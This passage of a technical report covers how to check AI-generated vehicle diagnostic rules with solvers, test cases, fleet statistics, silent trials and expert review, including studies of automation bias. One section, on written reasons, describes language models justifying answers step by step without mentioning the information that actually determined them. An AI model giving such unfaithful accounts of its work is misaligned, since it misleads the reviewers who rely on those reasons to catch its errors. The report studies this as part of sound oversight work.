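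COVER's other findings often turned out to be intentional. A Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone equipment had one rule for four warning lamps and another for three of the same four, each with a different list of circuit cards to replace. When all four lamps were on, both rules matched. The program happened to try the four-lamp rule first, so technicians got the right list. Preece and Shinghal classed this as an anomaly but not an error, although they noted that it made the system harder to maintain. A carmaker's server that evaluates every rule independently would have no such order, so the car would match both error patterns.

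In the late 1990s, computer scientists at the University of Tübingen began using a SAT solver on the product rules of DaimlerChrysler, then the maker of Mercedes cars. These rules determine which options a customer can combine and which parts the factory needs. For example, every police car must have a high-capacity battery and no model badge on the boot (Sinz, 2002). The collection had up to about 1,500 variables and 10,000 rules.

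*Formal methods for the validation of automotive product configuration data* (Sinz, Kaiser and Küchlin, 2003) describes a tool called BIS that checks whether each option can appear in at least one valid car. When an option can't, the tool searches for a minimal set of rules that together exclude it. For one option on a C-class saloon, it reduced 821 rules to three. In a sample of 50 such alerts, it cut the number of rules a person had to read by 99 per cent, and the search never took more than a minute on the hardware of the time. Reviewers of diagnostic rules would need similar help, because an alert that two rules clash is of little use if finding the cause takes hours.

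BIS found real errors in rules that experienced staff had already checked. In one case, the rules correctly excluded an option because a design oversight had made the car physically impossible to build. Sinz and colleagues admit that the errors were somewhat esoteric, though some would have been costly. They also had to add facts to their logical model several times to get rid of false alerts. Some alerts concerned situations that another part of the process already handled. Reviewers who see too many such alerts will stop reading them.

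Product rules could also help the checks catch more errors in diagnostic rules. For example, a candidate might require one code from the trailer module and another from the folding-roof module, when the maker doesn't sell a tow bar for its convertibles. Both codes exist, but no car can store both. A solver given the candidate and the product rules would find this conflict.

### A language model behind formal checks on the railway

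A recent railway project combines these older methods with a language model. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes the project, which was carried out at the French company CLEARSY. In the European Train Control System (ETCS), beacons in the track send trains data such as speed limits and distances, and a mistake in the data can let a train go too fast. Claude, Anthropic's language model, drafted 82 formal rules that the data must satisfy, for instance that two beacons in the same group must be at least five metres apart. A solver applies the rules to the track data and lists every violation, while human reviewers check the rules.

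In a trial on a track with deliberate mistakes, the solver ran 42 of the rules in about five minutes. It found violations of seven rules, each matching a planted mistake, and no violations of 28. The remaining seven had nothing to check, because the track had no item of the kind they covered. The solver reports these separately instead of counting them as passed. The same distinction would help with diagnostic rules, because a rule might cause no false alarms on a model only because it can never become true there.

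The evidence that the checks stop the language model's mistakes is still modest. In the one case the paper documents in detail, Claude wrote a correctly formed scenario for a train simulator, but the simulator did not load it because two checksums were missing. This was a formal error that would not have put any train at risk. Claude also made substantive mistakes, such as confusing positions along one stretch of track with positions on the whole line, and either the tools or a reviewer caught them. Lecomte and Germain have not yet published how many drafts the reviewers accepted, corrected or rejected.

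The paper reports that only 43 of the 147 requirements it draws from the specifications can be checked from the track data, and only 22 of those 43 have a formal rule so far. The other 60 rules cover engineering practice and internal consistency. Automated checks miss violations of any requirement that has no formal rule. A wrong rule is worse because it lets errors through while appearing to check for them, and the paper leaves it to human reviewers to find such rules.

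For carmakers, that warning applies to the main product as well as to the checks on it. CLEARSY uses rules to find mistakes in data, but a rule-generating agent's product is the rules themselves, which may be mistaken. The railway reviewers can at least compare each of the 22 rules that come from the specifications with the clause it is meant to express, but a new vehicle fault has no specification.

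### Would the test cases notice a changed rule?

Engineers can also write test cases for a rule, each with a set of codes and the right answer. But a rule can pass every test just because the tests are too easy. Mutation testing checks for this. A program makes a small change to the rule, such as swapping AND for OR, and reruns the tests. If every test still passes, the tests don't distinguish the original rule from the altered one.

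Suppose we test the ABS rule on three cars. Car A has codes 1 and 2, so the rule should flag it. Car B has codes 1, 2 and 3. Code 3 means its battery is weak, so the rule should not flag it. Car C has only code 1, so the rule should not flag it either.

| Change to the rule | Car A | Car B | Car C | Do the tests notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | flagged | not flagged | not flagged | – |
| First AND becomes OR | flagged | not flagged | flagged | yes |
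| Second AND becomes OR | flagged | flagged | flagged | yes |
| NOT removed | not flagged | flagged | not flagged | yes |
| OR becomes AND | not flagged | not flagged | not flagged | yes |
| "OR dtc4" removed | flagged | not flagged | not flagged | no |

The tests detect every change of a single operator, but not the loss of the exception for the wheel-speed signal. That error would leave sixty cars with bad connectors and weak batteries without a warning. A solver can supply the missing test. Given "original rule AND NOT altered rule", it returns a car with all four codes, which only the original rule flags. If the solver finds no such car for this formula or for "altered rule AND NOT original rule", the two rules are equivalent and no test can distinguish them.

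The expected answers for the tests have to come from an expert or from repair records. If the agent that wrote the rule also writes the answers, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding as the rule. Mutation testing won't reveal this, because it evaluates the tests, not the rule.

Researchers have also measured rule checkers by planting faults for them to find. Three of the five studies of checking methods that Preece reviews in *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* (2001) did this. At the University of Minnesota, a simple checker that only compared pairs of rules found 38 per cent of the faults planted in the specification of a small system, 27 per cent in the design and 19 per cent in the finished program. Test cases based on the system's intended functions found 62 to 92 per cent, but the system was small enough to test exhaustively,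 which is rare.

In a study closer to vehicle diagnostics, researchers at the University of Savoie planted errors in three copies of a 207-rule system for diagnosing aerospace faults. Two checkers and a test-case generator together found at least 61 per cent of the errors in each copy. No single tool could be relied on to find much more than a third, and fewer than 29 per cent of the detected errors were found by more than one tool. Preece notes that three copies are too few for firm statistics, but the small overlap is a good reason to use several kinds of check.

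The third study, at the American company SAIC, tested how well people found faults with the checkers. Groups of developers and specialists searched two nuclear-power systems for planted faults. Groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many as groups without one, in 18 per cent less time and with half as many false reports. Groups with the existing tool still found only 59 per cent of the faults, and groups with a simulated better version found 69 per cent.

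People chose the faults in these studies, and a language model may make different ones. It probably makes fewer errors that leave a rule contradictory and more that leave a rule plausible but wrong. If so, the checkers would catch a smaller share of its errors.

### A consistent rule for the wrong fault

The candidate rule that also requires a code for low brake fluid would miss 294 of the 300 affected cars but pass every check in this section. All five of its codes exist, a car can store them together, and each condition affects the result.

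Missing codes are just as hard to detect. In the CAREP test, the average first-ranked rule lacked more than half of the expert's codes, and a formula with codes left out is usually still consistent. A solver could identify exactly which cars such a rule misses by comparing it with the correct formula, but anyone who had that formula would not need the candidate rule. For a new fault, the only substitute for the correct formula is data from vehicles whose condition is known.

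The facts that engineers give the solver can be wrong too. Sinz and colleagues point out that their logical model might differ from DaimlerChrysler's database, and that the database might differ from the actual cars. Zhang's group found that the routines that set fault codes do not always match their written requirements. A solver that works from those requirements can therefore reach conclusions that follow logically but are wrong about the software in the car.

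The name of the fault isn't part of a rule's formula, so no solver can detect that a rule for corroded connectors is mislabeled "ABS module defective".

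## How much fleet data does it take to trust a rule?

A carmaker needs about 3,000 confirmed cases of a fault, with no misses, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a rule misses fewer than one faulty car in a thousand. Few faults produce that many cases, and rare, severe ones almost never do. Fleet data is better for measuring false alarms because there are plenty of sound cars. Both measurements depend on knowing which cars have the fault, and the usual records don't show this reliably.

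### Which cars really have the fault?

The best label for a test car comes from someone who looked at the part. For the invented ABS fault, that means a technician opened the connector, found corrosion and repaired it, and the module then stayed connected over months of driving. Cars labeled sound need checking too, because a connector may have begun to corrode without anyone having complained.

*Realistic fault detection of li-ion battery via dynamical deep learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this standard. It tested programs on 55 electric cars with battery faults and 292 without. Drivers reported the problems, and engineers confirmed each case from signs such as overheating, short range or lithium plating (a build-up of metal inside the cell). The researchers deleted the data from around the time of failure, so a program had to detect faults days ahead. But the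 labels aren't fully independent of the data, because the engineers also looked for unexpected voltage changes and the programs used voltage data too.

A label from an old rule only records the old rule's output. Suppose the old rule misses the sixty cars that have both a corroded connector and a weak battery. A better candidate that finds them would appear to raise sixty false alarms. The CAREP test used labels of this kind, so it could not have shown that a candidate was better than the expert's rule. *Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults* (2024), a study of US Army vehicles, used fault codes as its target because the data contained no record of actual failures. Fault codes may be good enough for a model that forecasts codes, but they can't validate a diagnostic rule that consists of them.

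Repair records are better but still ambiguous. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) covers one engine component in Scania trucks and counts it as failed if a workshop replaced it or marked it as repaired. But workshops sometimes replace sound parts. *autowerkstatt4null* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system for car workshops, reports that ruling out possible causes one by one can take hours or days. A technician in a hurry may fit a new part instead. Data centres have a similar problem. *HardwareDx* (2026) points out that if a technician reseats several components at once and the server recovers, it is hard to tell which of them was faulty. Its developers therefore test their system on a "golden set" of recent repairs that experts have filtered.

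A warranty code is often weaker still, because a workshop enters it to classify a claim, and it may identify the new part but not why the workshop fitted it. In the 2024 study by Math and colleagues, experts defined the repair and warranty labels after looking at all the car's fault codes, so the fault codes had already influenced the labels.

Some cars are also missing from the records. Scania only receives repair data from its own workshop network, so Kharazian's team included only trucks with a complete service history. A carmaker that did the same would probably exclude many older cars, because their owners are more likely to use independent garages. Older cars are also the most likely to have corroded connectors.

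When the evidence is unclear, several people can judge it separately. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), which concerns online software, three engineers label each case without seeing one another's answers, and a senior engineer settles disagreements. Those labels describe what an expert should see in the data, but a diagnostic rule has to be right about the connector itself. The people who label test cars should therefore examine the part, without knowing whether the rule flagged the car.

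Confirmed cases are scarce, at least outside the carmakers' own data. Masse (2026), in *Public Battery Field Data*, collected 37 public datasets from batteries in use and counted 957 faults, but only 236 of the affected batteries were in passenger cars. Several datasets label a car as faulty or abnormal without identifying the fault. An earlier version counted 6,465 faults because it included thousands of charging sessions labelled as faulty, some of which were only automatic cut-offs for high temperature.

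### Test cars the agent has never seen

A rule can fit the cars it came from and fail on others, so the maker has to withhold some confirmed cases from the agent. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained a program on the Scania data to predict failures. It wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the training trucks that had no failure due soon, and 64 per cent of such trucks in the test data. Part of the gap probably arose because each test truck's history was cut off at a random point, but the training figures alone would have badly misled a fleet manager.

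Agents make this problem worse because they can try many rules quickly. A candidate that misses 3 per cent of faulty cars has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 100 confirmed cases. If an agent tries 20 such candidates on the same cars, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one catches all 100 is about 62 per cent. The final test should therefore use cars that the agent can't query, and each candidate should get one attempt.

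The same car must not appear in both the data used to develop a rule and the data used to test it. This is easy to get wrong. Masse found that two public sets of battery data shared 49 vehicles, including 16 labelled abnormal, so a rule developed on one set and tested on the other would be tested partly on cars already used to develop it.

Splitting the data by date is a harder test than splitting it at random. Engineers might write the rule from data up to June and test it on cars that developed the fault from July onwards. This tests whether the rule still works in a new season, on new production batches and with new software. Kharazian and colleagues assigned trucks to training and test sets at random, and Math and colleagues describe a split of 70, 15 and 15 per cent but no separation by date. Their results are therefore better evidence about other vehicles from the same period than about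 next year's.

Results also need to be separated by vehicle model and software version. In the Scania data, a software update to a control unit could reset its counters to zero. An update to a car could likewise change how long a fault must last before the unit stores a code. If a rule then fails on one version, an average across all versions can hide it. In *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, Dahiya and Gupta (2026) tested a program on measurements from a truck engine. It wrongly diagnosed a fault in 6.7 per cent of the healthy groups of measurements, and all of these errors came from 2 of the 21 test runs. If the runs were the same size, the error rate in those two was about 70 per cent.

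If an expert's rule already exists, engineers can run it and the candidate on the same confirmed cases. Suppose they have 300 cars with corroded connectors:

| | Old rule flags | Old rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flags | 262 | 20 |
| Candidate misses | 8 | 10 |

The candidate finds 282 cars and the old rule finds 270, but the candidate misses eight cars that the old rule finds. A reviewer should look at those eight first. They might all be the same car model. Joining the two rules with OR would find 290 cars, but it would also produce both rules' false alarms.

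### What zero missed faults can prove

Suppose engineers run a rule on n confirmed cases and it misses none. The true miss rate, m, may still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper on side effects that no patient in a small trial had, gives the exact formula. The shortcut, known as the rule of three, works for samples of more than about 30.

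| Confirmed cases, none missed | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rule that catches every fault in 100 cases, CAREP's minimum for each pattern, could still miss up to 3 per cent of faulty cars. If the rule misses one case, the number of cases needed to show a miss rate of at most 0.1 per cent rises to about 4,700.

The bound also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug safety. If 3,000 cases are spread evenly over ten vehicle models, each model has 300 cases and a bound of 1 per cent. Cases that resemble one another provide less evidence than the formula implies. A hundred cars from one coastal town, all with connectors from the same batch, reveal little about cars elsewhere.

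Trusting a rule also requires that someone has looked for the faults it missed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no side effects means little unless the search was thorough. A workshop that opens the connectors only on flagged cars will never find a missed fault, however bad the rule is.

### Most flagged cars can be sound

Suppose 100 cars in a fleet of one million have the fault, and a rule detects it with a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 99.9 per cent.

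1. Of the 100 faulty cars, the rule flags 95 and misses 5.
2. Of the 999,900 sound cars, it flags 0.1 per cent, or about 1,000.
3. The positive predictive value is 95 / (95 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent.

Ten out of eleven owners who get the message have a sound car. Specificity makes most of the difference:

| Specificity | Faulty cars flagged | Sound cars flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
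| 99% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

Raising the sensitivity to 100 per cent at the original specificity would barely change the predictive value. Overall accuracy is not useful either, because a rule that never flags a car would be right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Data from real fleets show the same effect. In the Scania test, Dimidov and colleagues' program flagged 128 of the 142 trucks that were approaching a failure, a sensitivity of 90 per cent. It also flagged 3,147 of the 4,903 other trucks, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged trucks were approaching a failure. That percentage would differ in Scania's actual fleet, because the company altered the repair rates before publishing the data.

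The calculation also shows why random inspections are impractical for finding missed faults. The five missed cars are among almost 999,000 that the rule did not flag, so technicians would have to open about 200,000 connectors to find one. Missed faults have to be found in other ways, such as through complaints, breakdowns, crash investigations and unrelated repairs.

### How many false alarms is one missed fault worth?

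A predictive value of 9 per cent may be perfectly acceptable if the fault is a battery fire and the check takes ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues express the trade-off as an expected cost per car. In slightly simplified notation, it is

cost = p(1 − s)F + [ps + (1 − p)f]I

Here p is the share of cars with the fault, s the sensitivity, f the share of sound cars that raise a false alarm, F the cost of a fault and I the cost of an inspection. The first part is the cost of missed faults, and the second is the cost of inspecting every flagged car. If an inspection always prevents the damage, flagging a group of cars saves money when the group's positive predictive value is greater than I/F.

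For electric-car batteries in China, the researchers estimated that a fault costs 1 to 5 million yuan and an inspection costs 8,000 to 55,000. At the midpoints of these ranges, inspecting flagged cars saves money if more than about 1 in 100 of them is faulty. The researchers estimated from 1.2 million cars that 0.038 to 0.075 per cent have a battery fault. At the midpoint of that range, inspecting no cars would cost about 1,700 yuan per car per year. The best program cut that to 850 yuan, but at its lowest-cost setting it caught only about half of the faults.

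Those savings are less certain than they look. The figures are possible only if the program raised almost no false alarms among the 292 sound cars. Even if it raised none, the rule of three allows a true false-alarm rate as high as 1 per cent, and at that rate inspections would cost another 315 yuan per car. The simplest method in the comparison cost 1,690 yuan, about the same as never inspecting any cars.

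Scania's experts assigned 7 to 10 penalty points to an unnecessary check and 200 to 500 to a failure that the program misses or predicts too late. The program by Dimidov and colleagues scored 37,733 points, 82 per cent of them from unnecessary checks. Predicting an imminent failure for every truck would have scored 49,671, the same as an earlier competition entry in their comparison, so it is well worth taking a few minutes to compare a rule with trivial alternatives, such as flagging every vehicle or none.

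Engineers shouldn't rely on a cost formula alone for a brake fault, because the cheapest setting might allow injuries that the maker could have prevented. It is safer to set a minimum sensitivity based on the fault's severity, then reduce false alarms as far as possible without going below that minimum. A Boolean rule has no threshold to adjust, so engineers have to trade sensitivity against false alarms by editing the rule itself. For example, removing the low-voltage code from the ABS rule would catch connectors whose voltage never stayed low long enough to store a code, but it would also flag cars that had lost contact with the module for other reasons.

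### Running the rule in silence

In a silent trial, the maker runs the rule on live fleet data and records the results without acting on them. The best-documented examples come from hospitals. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one for a program that predicts from ultrasound images of infants' kidneys which children will need surgery for a blockage. The program ranked a blocked kidney above an unblocked one in 90 per cent of comparisons on held-out images from the original collection, but in only 50 per cent on new patients, which is no better than chance. At the chosen threshold, it flagged every kidney among the new patients.

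The researchers first suspected that the cause was a difference in the patients, since the new ones were younger and more of their blockages were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, as the program had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the figure to about 85 per cent, and it was 91 per cent in a second silent trial after retraining.

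A test on stored data would not have revealed this, and a fleet could easily have a similar problem. If a server update changed how the weak-battery code is written, "NOT dtc3" would be true for every car. During a silent trial, engineers would see the number of flagged cars jump, and no owner would get a needless message. *artificial intelligence in context* (2025) adds that such trials can help choose thresholds and test whether a system fits into the staff's work. For example, a carmaker could use one to find out whether its workshops can handle 1,000 extra appointments.

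Silent trials are much better at measuring false alarms than missed faults. In the fleet of one million, a three-month trial might produce hundreds of false alarms, enough for a good estimate of their rate. But if the 100 faults appear evenly over a year, only 25 would occur during the trial. Even if the rule caught all 25, its true miss rate could still be as high as 11 per cent.

A silent trial also raises an ethical problem that is smaller in hospitals. Doctors still saw the infants in the trial by Kwong and colleagues and decided on treatment as usual, but a flagged car may have nobody checking its brakes. Existing warnings should therefore stay on during the trial, and the maker should decide beforehand which results an expert must examine at once and when to contact the owner.

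### Faults too rare to count

If 100 cars in a million have a dangerous fault, the maker would need a fleet of 30 million to collect 3,000 cases, and it would have to let the fault develop in all 3,000 cars. Fleet data alone therefore can't establish that a rule is safe to rely on for rare, severe faults. Tracking after release adds cases slowly, so much of the evidence has to come from engineering analysis, test benches and the parts.

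Engineering analysis starts with how the fault develops. For the ABS connector, engineers would list the ways water can interrupt the contacts and work out which codes each should produce on each software version. They might find that the other control units store the lost-communication code only after two seconds without a signal. The rule would miss shorter interruptions, however well it did on past cases.

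Engineers can test that reasoning by injecting faults. On a hardware-in-the-loop bench, like the one Abboush and colleagues used for engine faults, they can interrupt the connection for one, two or three seconds, with a strong or weak battery, and see which codes appear. They can create dangerous conditions safely, and they know exactly which fault is present. But repeating a test 3,000 times on one bench does not give the 0.1 per cent bound, because it does not test 3,000 different cars.

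Dahiya and Gupta's truck-engine study shows both the value and the limits of injected faults. They created 31,500 faulty groups of measurements, but all came from 217 operating points of a single engine. When the program gave a diagnosis, it was right 92.1 per cent of the time. For readings that were wrong by a constant factor, it was right only 63.1 per cent of the time, a weakness that would be hard to find by waiting for real failures. The researchers then injected kinds of fault absent from the training data, such as stuck readings and two faulty sensors at once. In 90 to 98 per cent of these cases, the program gave one of its five familiar diagnoses. Injected faults test only what an engineer has thought of, and Dahiya and Gupta say that use in vehicles would still require tests with observed failures.

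Taking parts apart can reveal causes that nobody considered. Engineers can open connectors from flagged cars, unflagged cars with brake complaints, and sound cars of the same age. If some modules lost contact because of a cracked solder joint rather than water, the rule has the wrong name or needs a second pattern. Even twenty parts can disprove an assumption about the cause, although they can't establish a miss rate of 0.1 per cent.

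Sometimes this work shows that the maker shouldn't depend on a rule at all. For instance, if the corroded connectors all come from one production batch, the maker can recall every car with a connector from that batch, including cars that haven't yet stored a code.

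## How well do experts catch errors in machine-written analysis?

Experts catch many of a machine's errors, but some also give up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. How often this happens seems to depend on how easily they can check the advice. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, and none of it from vehicle diagnostics.

How well experts catch errors matters most when neither a solver nor fleet data can reveal a mistake, because a reviewer then has to find it by reading the candidate rule and the reasons given for it.

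### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, or to overlook what it did not flag. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, call the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A reviewer makes a commission error by approving the ABS rule with its needless condition about low brake fluid, and an omission error by not noticing that the rule lacks the exception for the wheel-speed signal. Omissions are probably the bigger worry with generated rules, because CAREP's rules often lacked codes that the experts had used, and nothing on a reviewer's screen marks a missing code.

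Anchoring is the pull of the first piece of information on later judgements. Researchers often measure it as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an engineer estimates that 20 per cent of the flagged cars have a corroded connector, the agent estimates 60 per cent, and the engineer then settles on 40. The engineer moved 20 points of the 40 that separated the two estimates, so the weight given to the agent's advice is 20/40, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the engineer ignored the advice, and 1 means that the engineer adopted it fully. A reviewer can't average two Boolean formulas this way but can still anchor on the agent's formula, for example by adjusting the operators without asking whether the agent chose the right codes.

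### What wrong advice does to experts

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built and tested CORA, a program that works rather like CAREP. It searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Forty-six dermatology physicians first answered 16 questions each on their own. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answers, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones.

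In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, or 65 per cent. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so a physician who already found the answer plausible may have been more likely to see support for it. Still, CAREP's language model also retrieves documents, including known rules, and can refer to them in its reasons, so a reviewer might accept a wrong rule for one sensor because the database contains a correct rule for a similar one.

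Rosbach's group asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and repeated the task two weeks later with a program's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the program. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake and 38 introduced one. On average, though, the program brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth.

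Those 38 mistakes are about 7 per cent of all assisted assessments. That total includes assessments in which the program was right, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the program, so some of the 38 may be ordinary variation.

The experts gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, 0.44 against 0.55 in a statistical model. A ten-second countdown changed the weights to 0.48 for the program's estimate and 0.50 for their own. It did not make harmful switches more frequent, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. More experienced experts relied on the program less.

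Experts trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's abstract, this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent in the group with unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The average includes the three cases without planted errors, so the difference on the other three was probably larger. About 70 per cent of the participants chose to consult the model, according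 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an older experiment that found a much larger effect. In it, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time with correct suggestions and 19.8 per cent with wrong ones. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The same paper describes an experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. A carmaker might therefore see a similar effect when a senior engineer reviews a colleague's draft.

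The most reassuring figures come from a trial with lung pathologists in which the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports 12 cases of harm from adopting a wrong AI output, which is 0.2 per cent of all observations but a tenth of those in which the AI was wrong. A carmaker could not expect a rate as low as 0.2 per cent from an agent whose drafts are often incomplete, even if its reviewers were just as careful.

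### Are people and AI better together?

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people without it (Hedges' g = 0.53, where g is the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations). In the 171 results that also had a score for AI alone, people with AI did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction for the meta-analysis, and people did small audits.

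*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks this result down by which of the two was better. Where people were better, the combination beat both, with g = +0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with g = −0.54. A plausible explanation is that people who know a subject better than the AI can also tell when the AI is wrong.

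Nobody has measured whether experts or agents are better at writing diagnostic rules, because the CAREP test treated the experts' rules as correct. If experts are still better at new faults, the 2024 result suggests that an agent's drafts could help them. If agents overtake the experts, a reviewer might make more rules worse than better. Even then, average performance wouldn't be enough to decide whether to keep the review, because its main purpose is to catch the few mistakes that could injure someone.

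Better agents might also make reviewers less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites an experiment in which recruiters given a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one.

### Experts doing their own work

Experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because participants often have no stake in the result. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) compared studies with conflicting findings on the bias. Much of the evidence for it came from online workers who were paid by the task and judged questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Other studies used experts but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. When experts did a realistic task from their own field, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found little or none.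 This pattern is encouraging for carmakers, whose reviewers know the vehicles and care about the outcome. But it rests on seven studies, and the radiologists who performed so badly when given wrong suggestions were also experts doing a familiar task.

The closest evidence to a car factory comes from a Siemens experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Factory workers made 9,600 assessments of electronic products, looking for missing, wrong or faulty components. A program gave each product a quality score from 0 to 100, and some workers also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9 per cent of the program's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 per cent for workers without them. Both rates are high, but these workers could look at a marked spot and tell whether a component was missing, while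 someone reviewing a diagnostic rule has to work from codes without seeing the part itself, such as a connector.

People can also trust a machine too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Cadets followed wrong advice at a rate of 3.9 per cent and the public at 9.0 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test omission errors. Rejecting a correct rule also harms a carmaker, because the fault then stays undetected until someone writes another rule.

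### Do written reasons make a rule safe to review?

CAREP gives a written reason with each rule, but this may not make review reliable. In Vaccaro's 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI in experiments where it gave explanations. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and average accuracy can rise even if people accept more wrong answers. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite one study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained errors. In another, biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy despite visual explanations.

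How well people catch an AI's errors may depend on how much work checking takes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research finding that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort.

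A reason for the ABS rule could contain statements of very different difficulty:

| Statement in the reason | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|
| Code 3 means a weak battery | Look up one description |
| Code 1 appears in 95 per cent of the affected cars | Run one database query |
| NOT dtc3 excludes cars whose only problem is the battery | Compare stored codes with repair records |
| The rule needs no other codes | Search the remaining codes, which is most of the work of writing the rule |

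Written reasons should therefore help reviewers catch errors in what the agent included much more than they help them notice omissions. A reviewer who has just confirmed three true statements may also be more inclined to believe the fourth.

The stated reason also may not be what produced the rule. Bokov and colleagues point to research in which language models justified an answer step by step without mentioning the information that had determined it. For example, the agent might copy the brake-fluid condition from a known rule for another fault, then explain that low fluid and lost contact both affect the brakes. An expert could show that the explanation is weak and delete the condition, but would not learn where it came from, and the same known rule could spoil the next candidate. Engineers can test for this by removing the known rule from the agent's input and generating the candidate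 several more times. If the condition disappears, the known rule was probably the source.

A rule can be right or wrong whether or not the agent's stated reason reflects how it arrived at the rule. Reviewers are therefore safer checking the claims in the reason against vehicle data than taking the reason as evidence that the agent worked carefully.

### The Competence Shadow

Experts who check a machine-written draft, even carefully, may put less time and imagination into looking for what it lacks. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this problem mathematically for safety engineering, where experts list the ways a product could hurt someone. The "shadow" is the narrowing of an expert's thinking around what the machine can do. Siddique divides experts' competence into domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, understanding of context, and judgement, and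 argues that language models are useful for standards and documentation but weaker in the last three.

Siddique describes four mechanisms. Scope framing occurs when the machine's draft sets the categories in which the expert thinks. If an agent presents the ABS fault as a supply-voltage problem, the reviewer may never consider water as the cause. Attention allocation is how experts divide their effort between checking the draft and looking for what it omits. Siddique estimates that 60 to 70 per cent goes into checking, which has a clear end and visible progress. Confidence asymmetry means that experts doubt their own findings more when the machine did not report them. Time compression occurs when managers see a draft appear in minutes and shorten the schedule.

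The model multiplies these effects. Let h be the share of safety issues that a person finds alone and a the share that the AI finds. When one person reviews the AI's draft, the expected share found is

Q = a + (1 − a) × f × s × r × t × h

Here f is the share of possible issues that the expert still considers after seeing the draft, s the share of effort left for independent search, r the share of their own findings that the expert keeps despite self-doubt, and t the share of the normal time available. Siddique sets h = 0.85, a = 0.65, f = 0.8, s = 0.3, r = 0.7 and t = 0.6. With these values, the reviewer finds about 9 per cent of the issues that the AI missed (f × s × r × t × h). Together, the AI and the reviewer find 68 per cent of all issues, against 85 per cent for a person working without AI.

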